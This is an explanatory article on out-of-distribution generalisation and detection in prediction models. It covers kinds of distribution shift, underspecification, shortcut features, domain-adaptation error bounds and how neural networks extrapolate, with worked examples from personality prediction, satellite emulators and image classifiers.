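# Out-of-distribution generalisation and detection: how prediction models handle unfamiliar inputs

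## What makes an input out-of-distribution?

A prediction model takes an input, such as a text or a medical scan, and returns an answer, such as a score or a category. Its developers train it by adjusting it to a sample of examples whose correct answers they know. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the source of those examples never or very rarely supplies inputs like it, and in-distribution if the source supplies them regularly. Most theory about a model's accuracy assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, but in practice they often don't. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists everyday cases such as scans from another hospital's machine, lane markings in another city and speech in another accent.

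### From forum posts to cover letters

The running example here is a model that infers personality from writing, described in *Automatic Extraction of Personality from Text* (Akrami, Fernquist and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained it on short Swedish texts to predict the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Nearly all the texts came from two discussion forums, a news site critical of immigration, and the news site of a national socialist party. Eighteen psychology students rated texts from −3 to 3 to provide the training labels. The researchers then tested the model on 186 cover letters whose writers had filled in a personality questionnaire, and its predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

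A domain is one source or kind of data, so forum posts are one domain and cover letters are another. The training distribution is the underlying pattern of which texts turn up in training, how often, and with which scores. A test set is a collection of examples with known answers that developers keep out of training and use to estimate accuracy. Here the cover letters are a test set from a new domain.

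Accuracy is always accuracy on some distribution. Write p(x,y) for the probability that a random draw yields text x with correct score y, f(x) for the model's prediction, and ℓ(f(x),y) for the loss, a penalty such as the squared difference between prediction and correct score. The expected error is then an average weighted by p:

expected error = Σ p(x,y) · ℓ(f(x),y), summed over all pairs of x and y (for continuous scores the sum becomes an integral).

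Training usually minimises the unweighted average loss over the sample. *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is a sound substitute for the expected error when the training examples and later inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. The OOD problem starts when the later inputs follow a different distribution q, which is unknown during training. The model is still the same function, but its expected error now weights each input by its probability under q. For example, misreading a courteous closing formula adds almost nothing to the expected error on a forum where such formulas are rare, but it adds more on cover letters, where they are common.

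### Four kinds of shift

Any joint distribution of inputs x and answers y can be written as p(x,y) = p(x)p(y|x), where p(x) is how common an input is and p(y|x) is how probable each answer is given that input. It can also be written as p(y)p(x|y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and then applied to cartoons, where a cat still counts as a cat. Cover letters contain less swearing and quarrelling than forum threads, and far more about qualifications. This difference would be pure covariate shift if any given passage corresponded to the same trait scores wherever it appeared.

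The relationship between text and personality, p(y|x), probably differs between forum posts and job applications, which is called concept shift. "I love meeting new people" is some evidence of extraversion on a forum, but weaker evidence in an application for a sales job, where it is close to compulsory. The Swedish study contains another source of concept shift, which is easier to overlook. The training scores are strangers' impressions of a short text, while the test scores are the writers' own questionnaire answers. Those two measures could disagree about the same text, so p(y|x) could change even if the applicants had written forum posts.

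Concept shift is also the hardest kind in principle. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers. For example, swapping the two answers in a yes-or-no task leaves every input unchanged but turns the best model into the worst.

Label shift is a change in p(y), how often each answer occurs, while p(x|y) stays the same. The four Swedish sources differ in p(y). Students rated a larger share of texts from the two news sites below zero, and more texts from the forums above zero, especially those from the family-life forum. The mix of scores therefore changes when a model trained on one site is applied to another, even if equally agreeable people write alike on both.

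When a trait becomes more or less common among writers, the probability that a given text came from someone with that trait changes too. Suppose a phrase appears in 20% of texts by highly neurotic writers and in 5% of texts by everyone else. If half the writers on a forum are highly neurotic, a text containing the phrase has an 80% chance of coming from one of them (0.10 out of 0.125). If only a tenth of job applicants are highly neurotic, the chance is about 31% (0.02 out of 0.065). So p(y|x) differs between the forum and the job applicants, even though highly neurotic writers and everyone else use the phrase at the same rates in both.

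Semantic shift means that inputs appear which belong to none of the training classes. Take a model that sorts writers by their most prominent trait and has never had an example labelled "neuroticism". For a writer whose most prominent trait is neuroticism, every answer it can give is wrong. Big Five scores are continuous, so a model that predicts them has no classes to fall outside. The closest equivalent is a text with no correct score at all, such as a letter that the applicant copied whole from a template. (The names vary between authors. Some surveys use "label shift" for the arrival of new classes.)

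Real shifts usually mix these kinds. The move to cover letters changes the inputs and the way the answer is measured. It very likely also changes the meaning of some phrases, and probably the spread of scores, since the researchers drew their best training set from texts that a student had rated at one of the two extremes. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics have found covariate shift or label shift alone insufficient for common adaptation tasks, and it analyses a shift that combines the two, for continuous scores as well as classes. The pure types are still useful because each needs a different correction. But calling a change "covariate shift" assumes that p(y|x) has stayed the same, which nobody can check from the inputs alone.

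### Rare inputs and absent ones

If the forum sample had included a few cover letters, collecting more data from the same source, or giving the letters more weight, could fix the shortage. Collecting more doesn't help if the source never yields a cover letter. A distribution's support is the set of inputs to which it gives some probability. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) distinguishes a "reweighted" shift, in which the test inputs stay within the training support but come in different proportions, from an out-of-support shift. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) studies the strictest version of out-of-support shift, where training and test inputs cover regions that do not overlap.

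In the weighted sum, a rare input has a small weight, so a mistake on it still raises the expected error slightly. An absent input has a weight of zero, so the model can give any answer for it without raising the error. For this reason, *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) warns that predictions outside the support can be arbitrarily wrong unless one adds assumptions about how the relation continues.

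*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem without using probabilities. A learner gets the correct label of every input in a finite region and must recover the rule for all inputs, of which there are infinitely many. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and every number from 1 to n has the label 0. The rule "always 0" fits, but so do "0 except at n+1", "0 except at n+2", and so on. A learner that prefers the simplest rule may well guess right, but only because of that preference, since the data fit all of these rules equally well. The paper proves that however few the candidate rules (beyond trivial cases) and however large the training region, there is some way to divide the inputs into observed and unobserved that makes the learner fail for some rule. Its practical example is a model that fits five-digit addition perfectly and fails on six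 digits.

Absence from the training data is too broad a test for whether an input is out-of-distribution. Almost any passage of more than a few sentences is unique, so by this test nearly every new forum post would qualify. A geometric definition has the same problem. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. But when data vary in many independent ways, the paper notes, even ordinary new examples from the same distribution fall outside that hull. It is more useful to ask whether the training data contain anything sufficiently similar to the input, and the answer depends on how similarity is defined.

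### Near, far, and by what measure

A model works on a representation of its input, which is a list of numbers that describes the input. Two texts that are close together in one representation can be far apart in another.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had language models polish texts that people had written. The rewrites changed in style but hardly in topic. When they compared each rewrite with its original in a representation designed to capture meaning, 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet personality classifiers trained on the originals did worse on the rewrites, with F1, an accuracy score that counts both misses and false alarms, falling from 0.658 to 0.602. Random guessing gets 0.514, so the classifiers lost nearly two-fifths of their margin over chance. Some links between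 words and traits also disappeared. For example, long words went with openness in the originals but not reliably in the rewrites, which is concept shift at the level of a single feature.

An input can look unfamiliar to a person and still be close to the training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests that each withheld a whole group of materials from training, such as every compound containing a certain chemical element. In one large database, their best model explained over 95% of the variation in the correct answers for 85% of the withheld elements. Most of the withheld materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. Models that describe an element by properties such as electronegativity can place a missing element near chemically similar ones. A language model that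 took the materials as text did worst on most of the withheld elements, and the researchers suggest that it may have been unable to relate a chemical symbol it had never been trained on to similar elements.

Whether an input counts as rare depends on how it is described. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that probability density changes with the coordinates. For example, which text lengths have low density depends on whether length is measured in words or in the logarithm of the number of words. The ratio of an input's densities under two distributions does not change in this way, which is a reason to ask which distribution the input is more typical of, rather than how unusual it is.

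With that caveat, near OOD inputs resemble the training inputs, and far OOD inputs clearly do not. For the Swedish model, posts from a third forum would be near, cover letters farther off, and a page of computer code very far. There is no agreed cut-off. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can set an absolute boundary in advance, because that would assume a perfect detector. It also reports a counterexample to the usual assumption that nearer inputs are harder to detect. With a classifier of reddish skin lesions, one common method detected unfamiliar red ink marks considerably better than black ones, although the red marks look more like the lesions.

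### Generalisation and detection

Unfamiliar inputs pose two separate problems. OOD generalisation means staying accurate on inputs from outside the training distribution, and OOD detection means recognising that they come from outside it. A system can succeed at either one and fail at the other.

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. When a detector built on a language model compared random pairs of one film review and one Yelp review, it scored the Yelp review as less familiar 98.7% of the time. Yet the classifier was right on 94.4% of the Yelp reviews, against 93.8% of the film reviews, because words of praise carry over from films to restaurants. A system that refused every input the detector flagged would have discarded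 many correct answers.

Li, Lu and colleagues showed the reverse case. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it images of dogs, so every answer it could give was wrong. Training had not required the classifier to use the features that separate dogs from cats, so its internal representations of the two largely overlapped, and a standard distance-based detector did barely better than chance.

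Improving a model on one problem can even make it worse on the other. The same researchers tested outlier exposure, which trains a model to give uncertain answers on a collection of unrelated inputs. It improved detection on most of their tests with new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

Developers have to decide whether a model should generalise to unfamiliar inputs or detect them, and the type of shift is a reasonable guide. Under covariate shift, a correct answer exists and the model may reach it, so generalisation is usually the better aim. Under semantic shift, no correct answer is available to the model, so detection is the only option. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) allows for exceptions. In high-risk work such as medical imaging, a model's owners may prefer that it reject anything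 unlike its training data, even inputs it might have handled correctly.

### Related detection problems

Several older fields also deal with detecting unusual inputs, and the survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues explains how they differ. Anomaly detection starts from a definition of "normal" and flags departures from it, such as a scratch on a factory part, without sorting the normal cases into classes. Novelty detection looks for new classes, usually so that someone can study them or train on them later. Outlier detection has no separate training stage, because the analyst already has all the data and searches it for unusual examples. An anomaly or outlier need not be evidence of a distribution shift. If one forum post in ten thousand is in verse, such a post is rare but still comes from the forum's usual distribution.

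Open-set recognition, the task closest to OOD detection, requires a classifier to sort known classes correctly and reject unknown ones. The survey treats the two as the same task for classifiers, but tested differently. Open-set researchers hold some classes of a dataset out of training, while OOD researchers take unfamiliar inputs from other datasets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead describes open-set recognition as a subset of OOD detection, limited to new classes within the same domain.

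The boundary between open-set recognition and OOD detection has mattered less since the arrival of models pretrained on huge collections of images and captions. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that open-set recognition had in effect merged into OOD detection, and that the definition of OOD had changed. For these models, researchers count an image as OOD if it matches none of the class names the user has listed, whatever the pretraining data contained. A zebra is out-of-distribution for a user who listed only cats and dogs, even if the model trained on thousands of zebras.

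## Why does a model that fits its training data go wrong elsewhere?

A model that scores well on a test set from its training domain has not merely memorised its sample, but neither its training nor that test involves the new domain. Its performance there depends on which function it happened to learn among the many that fit the training domain equally well, whether it can express the true relation between inputs and outputs, which features it uses, and whether that relation still holds. Many real failures have more than one of these causes.

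### Many functions fit the same data

Early in an epidemic, models that fit the same case counts can predict very different outcomes. In a simple standard model, an infected person passes the disease to β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so we can estimate this rate from the early counts, but not β or D separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. The two curves start out nearly identical, but the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with less than 5%.

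*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses an epidemic curve to introduce underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. In the epidemic example, more early case counts would give a more precise growth rate, but the transmission rate (β) and the duration of infection (D) would stay as uncertain as before, because many combinations of the two produce the same early growth.

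Neural networks have far more adjustable values than an epidemic model, so many more combinations of those values can fit the training data equally well but give different predictions elsewhere. In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and changed only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the network's starting values. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracies varied more on distorted ones. Classifiers of retinal photographs also differed more from each other on images from a type of camera that was absent from training.

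People tend to inherit neighbouring DNA variants together, so a genetic risk score can use any one of a correlated group and predict a trait about equally well in the population that supplied the data. In another population, the same variants may be less strongly correlated, and then how well the score predicts depends on which one it uses.

A developer who trains one model and checks it on held-out data has therefore picked one function more or less at random from a large set. The held-out score can't improve the choice, because all the functions in the set score roughly the same. Choosing better requires other information, such as test results from another domain or a good reason to expect a relation of a particular form.

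### A model too simple for the truth

Even when only one function fits the training data best, that function can be wrong. Suppose the truth is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model can only be a straight line. The slope with the smallest average squared error is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The best line also passes through the point (1/2, 1/3), the averages of x and x², so its equation is y = x − 1/6.

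This line fits its training data well, with an R² (the share of the variation in y that it explains) of about 0.94 and no error larger than 1/6. At x = 2, however, it predicts 1.83 instead of 4. For inputs between 2 and 3, its R² is about −7.3. A negative R² means that the line predicts worse than always guessing the average of the test answers.

The best straight-line fit to y = x² for inputs between 2 and 3 is 5x − 6.17, with an R² above 0.99. In general, the best slope on the range from a to a + 1 is 2a + 1. The best line depends on where the inputs lie, but the relation y = x² is the same everywhere, so this is pure covariate shift. More data from between 0 and 1 would not help, since even an infinite sample would give the line x − 1/6. Importance weighting, which counts training examples more heavily if they are common in the new domain, would not help either, because no training example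 lies between 2 and 3. But a model with an x² term could recover the curve from three points and be right at every x.

Between 2 and 3, the old line has an average squared error of about 17.34, which splits into two parts. The best line there still has an error of 1/180, because no straight line can follow a curve exactly. The remaining 17.33 is the average squared gap between the two lines. *Machine-Learning Emulation of Satellite Greenhouse Gas Retrievals* (Gognadze, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2026) derives this split for linear models in general and uses it to explain a practical failure.

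The GOSAT satellite records the spectrum of infrared sunlight reflected from the Earth. A physics-based program calculates carbon dioxide and methane concentrations from each spectrum, but it is slow, so the researchers trained faster models, called emulators, to imitate it. They trained on 80% of the data from 2020 and tested on the rest of 2020 and on the next three years. One emulator was a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many of its coefficients to zero. The others were a neural network, XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees) and k-nearest neighbours (which averages the most similar training cases). The table gives typical errors over land, as a percentage of the physics program's result. "With time" means that the emulator's inputs included the date of the observation.

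| Emulator | Methane, 2020 | Methane, 2023 | CO₂, 2020 | CO₂, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.69 | 2.58 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Lasso with time | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Neural network with time | 0.65 | 1.20 | 0.46 | 1.87 |
| XGBoost | 1.01 | 2.71 | 0.44 | 1.09 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.73 | 2.75 | 0.49 | 1.12 |

The plain Lasso's methane error rose every year, to 1.18% in 2021, 1.92% in 2022 and then 2.58%. One of the model's inputs is a prior estimate of the methane concentration from a simulation of the atmosphere. Throughout 2020, the physics program's result was roughly this estimate plus a constant, so a linear model could fit that year well by relying on that relationship. From 2021 the difference between the estimate and the program's result grew, and the Lasso's predictions fell further below the program's results each year.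 The inputs had changed but the program had not, so the same complete set of inputs would still have produced the same result.

The Lasso's simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because the flexible emulators also got worse at methane. As Gognadze and colleagues point out, the 2020 data don't determine how the result depends on the spectra once the difference from the prior estimate stops being constant. This is underspecification again, in addition to misspecification (the technical name for a model that can't express the truth). For carbon dioxide, flexibility was a disadvantage. XGBoost had the lowest error over land in 2020 and the Lasso the highest, but by 2023 XGBoost's error was twice the Lasso's. The model with the x² term does well in the toy example because it has the right form, which flexibility alone doesn't guarantee.

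Adding the date as an input largely corrected the Lasso's methane predictions over land and cut its 2023 error over the ocean from 2.41% to 1.32%. Compared with independent ground-based measurements, the Lasso's predictions for 2021–2023 were too low by about 31 parts per billion on average without the date and about 5 with it. But the date helps only if the trend of 2020 continues at a similar pace and the other inputs don't already capture it. For carbon dioxide, the prior estimate seems to have contained most of the trend already. Adding the date for carbon dioxide made the Lasso slightly worse over land by 2023 and tripled the neural network's error.

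### Shortcut features

A model can also be flexible enough and still rely on the wrong part of the input. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use the shapes' positions instead of their appearance.

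Position was a shortcut feature here: it predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in those pictures shows that shape is the intended feature, and people assume that it is only because they already know what stars and moons are.

In the star example, several features fit the training data equally well. Often, though, the shortcut fits better than the intended feature, so ordinary training favours it. Suppose that half of a set of photographs show cows, that grass appears in 95% of the cow photographs and 5% of the others, and that judging by shape is right 90% of the time whatever the background. If these are the only two cues, the most accurate rule is to answer "cow" whenever there is grass, because grass is more often right when the cues conflict. This rule is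 right 95% of the time, against 90% for shape. On a beach without grass, it misses every cow, while shape still finds 90% of them. A developer who compared the two rules on held-out photographs from the same set would still choose the grass rule.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* calls failures of this kind structural, to distinguish them from those due to underspecification. Its example is surgical ink. Doctors sometimes use it to mark skin lesions that worry them, so ink in a photograph is real evidence of cancer within the training data. When a failure is due to underspecification, the same training procedure could have returned a model that does well in the new domain and is just as accurate in the training domain, but removing a structural shortcut usually lowers accuracy in the training domain.

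Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to four parts of the training process:

- **The data.** Cows do usually stand on grass, so a larger collection of ordinary photographs has the same bias as a small one. The researchers conclude that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear when a dataset grows.
- **The loss.** The usual penalty for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Once a shortcut has raised that probability to 0.99, the penalty is about 0.01, and learning the animal's shape as well would gain almost nothing.
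- **The optimiser.** Networks learn through many small adjustments, each of which reduces the loss a little, and this process tends to arrive at simple functions first. A single local texture is often simpler to compute than an overall shape.
- **The architecture.** The star-and-moon network had a separate connection for every position in the picture, which made position easy to use. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, could not have taken that shortcut.

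All four affected a classifier that was trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that staff place on the scan. Since pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, the classifier could predict it fairly well from the hospital alone. Testing on a random split of the scans could not have exposed this, because the training and test sets would have included the same hospitals.

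Models can learn shortcuts from text too. The early language model BERT did better than chance at picking the right line of argument in one dataset by detecting words such as "not". Its accuracy fell to chance when researchers removed those cues. Removing a known shortcut is not always enough, because other features may carry the same information. Amazon's experimental hiring tool favoured men, and removing applicants' names would not have fixed this, since the names of women's colleges also revealed gender. A personality model trained on forum posts could similarly use the vocabulary of a particular forum as a shortcut.

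Models that fit their training data but go wrong elsewhere do generalise, but in what Geirhos and colleagues describe as an unintended direction. For example, image classifiers that rely on texture will label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, which is consistent with what they learned. A model transfers to a new domain if the features it happens to use are still there and still mean the same thing.

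### When the correct answers change

In concept shift, the features are still present, but their relationship to the correct answer changes. No amount of data from the old domain can reveal this change. For example, a model might be trained on forum posts and then used to judge from cover letters whether the writers are extraverted. Two worlds could have identical posts, identical personality scores for the posts' writers and identical cover letters, but different scores for the letters' writers. A training procedure that receives the scored posts and the unscored letters has the same information in both worlds, so it returns the same model. If the correct answers differ between the worlds for 30% of the letters, the model gets each of those letters wrong in one world or the other, so in at least one world it is wrong on at least 15% of all letters. Finding out which world is real requires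 scores for some of the cover letters or outside knowledge about job applications.

Whether a change counts as concept shift also depends on which inputs the model receives. In the satellite example, a given prior estimate of methane went with a higher result in 2023 than in 2020. An emulator given only that estimate would have faced concept shift, while one given all the physics program's inputs faced covariate shift. Similarly, if a personality model were also told whether each text is a job application, the relation between input and answer might be stable. But if every training text is a forum post, the model has no examples labelled as applications to learn from, so the problem becomes an input value missing from the training data rather than a changed relation.

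### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on how badly a model can do in a new domain. It applies to yes-or-no classification, so for a personality trait one would first have to turn the scores into categories such as "above average" and "not above average". Write S for the old (source) domain, T for the new (target) domain, h for the trained model and H for the set of all functions that the model could have become in training. Then:

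error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S,T) + λ

The source error is the share of wrong answers in the old domain, which a held-out test set estimates.

The middle term, half the HΔH-divergence, measures how much the rate of disagreement between two functions in H can change from one domain to the other. If two functions give different answers for 2% of forum posts and 42% of cover letters, the gap for that pair is 0.40. The term is the largest gap for any pair in H. Unlabelled texts are enough to estimate it, because it depends only on the functions' answers and not on the correct ones.

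The last term, λ, is the sum of the best joint predictor's errors in the two domains. The best joint predictor is the function in H that makes this sum smallest. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if both domains have the same labelling rule and that rule is in H.

The proof compares h with the best joint predictor, h*. If h is wrong on a target input, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so h's target error is at most h*'s target error plus their rate of disagreement in the target domain. By definition, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source domain by at most the divergence term. In the source domain, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities bounds h's target error by its source error plus the divergence term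 plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

The divergence term reflects underspecification and shortcuts, because functions that agree in the old domain, such as "grass means cow" and "this shape means cow", can disagree in the new one. Misspecification and concept shift raise λ, because no single function in H then suits both domains.

### Why the limit is too loose to forecast an error rate

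The divergence is calculated for the worst pair of functions in H, but the actual model and h* may behave much more alike. A common way to estimate it is to train a classifier to tell which domain an unlabelled text comes from. If the classifier mistakes 10% of forum posts for letters and 10% of letters for posts, the term is about 0.8 or more (one minus the sum of the two error rates). The limit is therefore close to 1 for domains that are easy to tell apart, even when their differences have nothing to do with the task. Film reviews and Yelp reviews are very easy to tell apart, yet the film-review classifier of Arora, Huang and He misclassified fewer than 6% of the Yelp reviews.

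Ben-David and colleagues had this problem themselves when classifying Amazon reviews of several types of product as positive or negative. When the old domain was books or DVDs and the new one was clothing, the distance alone was well above one half, which is the error rate of flipping a coin.

Working from samples adds another term:

4 √((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. The VC dimension of H, d, measures its flexibility as the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible combination. The review classifiers used 1,600 words and word pairs, so d was 1,601, and there were between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each type. With 5,000 reviews and δ at 5%, this term alone adds about 9.7 to the limit, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term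 to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews from each domain.

The third difficulty is that λ depends on the correct answers in the new domain. Ben-David and colleagues assumed that it was negligible for product reviews, reasoning, plausibly, that praise and complaint use much the same words for every product. They also observed that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere. It would be much bolder to assume a small λ for personality in forum posts and cover letters.

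Later work has tightened the limits without solving the problem. Allowing fewer functions in H can shrink the divergence, but *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) points out that this raises λ, which nobody can observe. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) evaluated existing limits on image classification and found them all vacuous, meaning too high to guarantee anything. Much of the looseness came from the sampling terms. The guarantees improved greatly when the researchers combined them with PAC-Bayes analysis, which limits the average error over a weighted range of models instead of the worst case over all of H.

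The theory has been more useful for comparisons. In the review experiments, models trained on sources that were easier to tell apart from the clothing reviews made more errors on the clothing reviews. The theory also implies that data from the old domain stops being useful once there is enough labelled data from the new one. With settings close to those of the experiments, this happens at about 3,130 labelled examples from the new domain, even if the old domain could supply an infinite number. In the experiments, old data also stopped reducing errors once there was enough new data.

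### What is impossible without assumptions

An upper limit doesn't rule out a better method that could do well even when the divergence or λ is large. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examined three assumptions that might make success possible without labels from the new domain: the inputs in the two domains are similar, some function in H has a low error in both, and the shift is pure covariate shift. They proved that if either of the first two is missing, the remaining two together can't guarantee success, whatever the method.

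Covariate shift is therefore a weaker assumption than it sounds, because even if the same rule holds in both domains, the training data may not show how that rule applies to inputs unlike those in training. The same paper proves that importance weighting is unsafe as a general remedy. Some pairs of tasks have identical available data, yet weighting greatly improves the model for one and badly damages it for the other.

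Some adaptation methods try to reduce the divergence between two domains by making the model represent their inputs similarly. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that this can fail when no single function has a low error on both domains. For example, if cover letters and forum posts need different rules, representing them similarly removes the information the model needs to apply the right one.

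Even when good assumptions hold, adapting a model to a new domain may still require too many examples to be practical. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, and with a small class of rules that contains the correct one for the new domain, the number of examples needed still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. It also shows that in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the new domain. This helps with a task like personality prediction, where cover letters are much easier to collect than questionnaire answers from the people who wrote them.

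## What does a model output when an input is very far from its training data?

A model's output for an input far from its training data depends strongly on the model's architecture, and nobody can guarantee that the output is accurate. Many neural-network classifiers become almost certain of their answers as inputs grow larger in magnitude. However, many networks drift towards a single constant answer as inputs become less like the training examples in kind. The same network can do both, so its confidence is a useful warning for some unfamiliar inputs but not others.

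### Straight lines outside the data

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units. If the input to such a network moves away from the all-zero input in a fixed direction, the output eventually follows a straight line. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network is linear within any region of inputs where no unit switches between zero and a positive output. A finite number of units can create only finitely many such regions, and a straight path can't return to a region it has left, so the path eventually stays in one region.

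We can't tell from this argument how far away the last border is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that the output can become nearly straight well before that border. For very wide networks with one hidden layer and idealised training, they proved that the slope comes within ε of its final value at a distance proportional to 1/ε. They also fitted straight lines to the predictions of ordinary networks outside the training range. The R² was always above 0.99, whatever the network's depth or width.

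A ReLU network can follow the curve y = x² closely within its training range but continue in a straight line outside it. Networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions well when they had two layers but not when they had four, because the extra layers produce higher powers.

Even when the true relation is linear, the training data must cover enough directions for extrapolation to work. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks extrapolated linear functions well when the training inputs lay in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when some input features always had the same sign in training, or one never varied. The researchers suggest that shortcut features may harm extrapolation in the same way, because some combinations of features are then missing from the training data.

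### How a classifier becomes almost certain

A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The model's confidence is the probability of the predicted class.

Suppose a ReLU network with no bias terms predicts from raw word counts whether a writer is extraverted. Multiplying every count by ten then multiplies the logit by ten. A forum post with a logit of 2 gets a confidence of 0.88. If someone pastes the same post ten times into one document, the logit becomes 20 and the confidence exceeds 0.9999999, although the document contains no new evidence.

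*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU classifiers with constants also become almost certain as the input grows. Beyond the last border between the network's linear regions, each class's logit changes along a straight line. The class with the steepest upward slope eventually leads the others by an ever-growing, unlimited margin, so its probability approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have exactly the same weights in the final region. Dividing all logits by a fixed number, a common remedy for overconfidence, only means that the input must be larger before the classifier becomes equally certain.

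Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 8.1 for one that recognised ten kinds of object, and 28.1 for one that read house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs exceeded the maximum pixel value, so they were no longer valid images, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to inputs with such a limit. But when the researchers cut the values back to the permitted range, each classifier was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

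A radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class to a ReLU classifier also prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes, because the extra class's probability eventually dominates theirs as the input moves away from the data.

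### Drifting towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on images and product reviews and found that their outputs tended to move closer to one constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often near the best answer a model could give if it ignored its input. They measured unfamiliarity by how easily a separate, simple model could be trained to tell test inputs from training inputs.

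This best constant depends on how training penalises errors. For an ordinary classifier, it is the class frequencies in the training data, so if 70% of the examples belong to one class, that class gets a probability of 0.7. For a network trained to predict a personality score by minimising squared error, it is the average training score. Such a network could give every cover letter roughly the same score, and no single score would look unusual. Its R² on the letters would then be about zero at best.

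The researchers attribute this behaviour to unfamiliar inputs producing smaller internal representations in the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a set of weights and adds constants, called biases. Training adapts the weights to patterns that are common in the training data. Less of an unfamiliar input's representation lies in the directions to which those weights respond, so the product of weights and representation is smaller. The effect grows over successive layers, until the biases largely determine the output.

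The logit of a two-class model can be written as w·φ + b, where φ is the last layer's representation, w the weights and b the bias. If b is 0 and a familiar input gives w·φ = 4, the model's confidence is 0.98. If an unfamiliar input gives a product a tenth as large, the logit is 0.4 and the confidence is 0.60. If the product is 0, the logit equals b.

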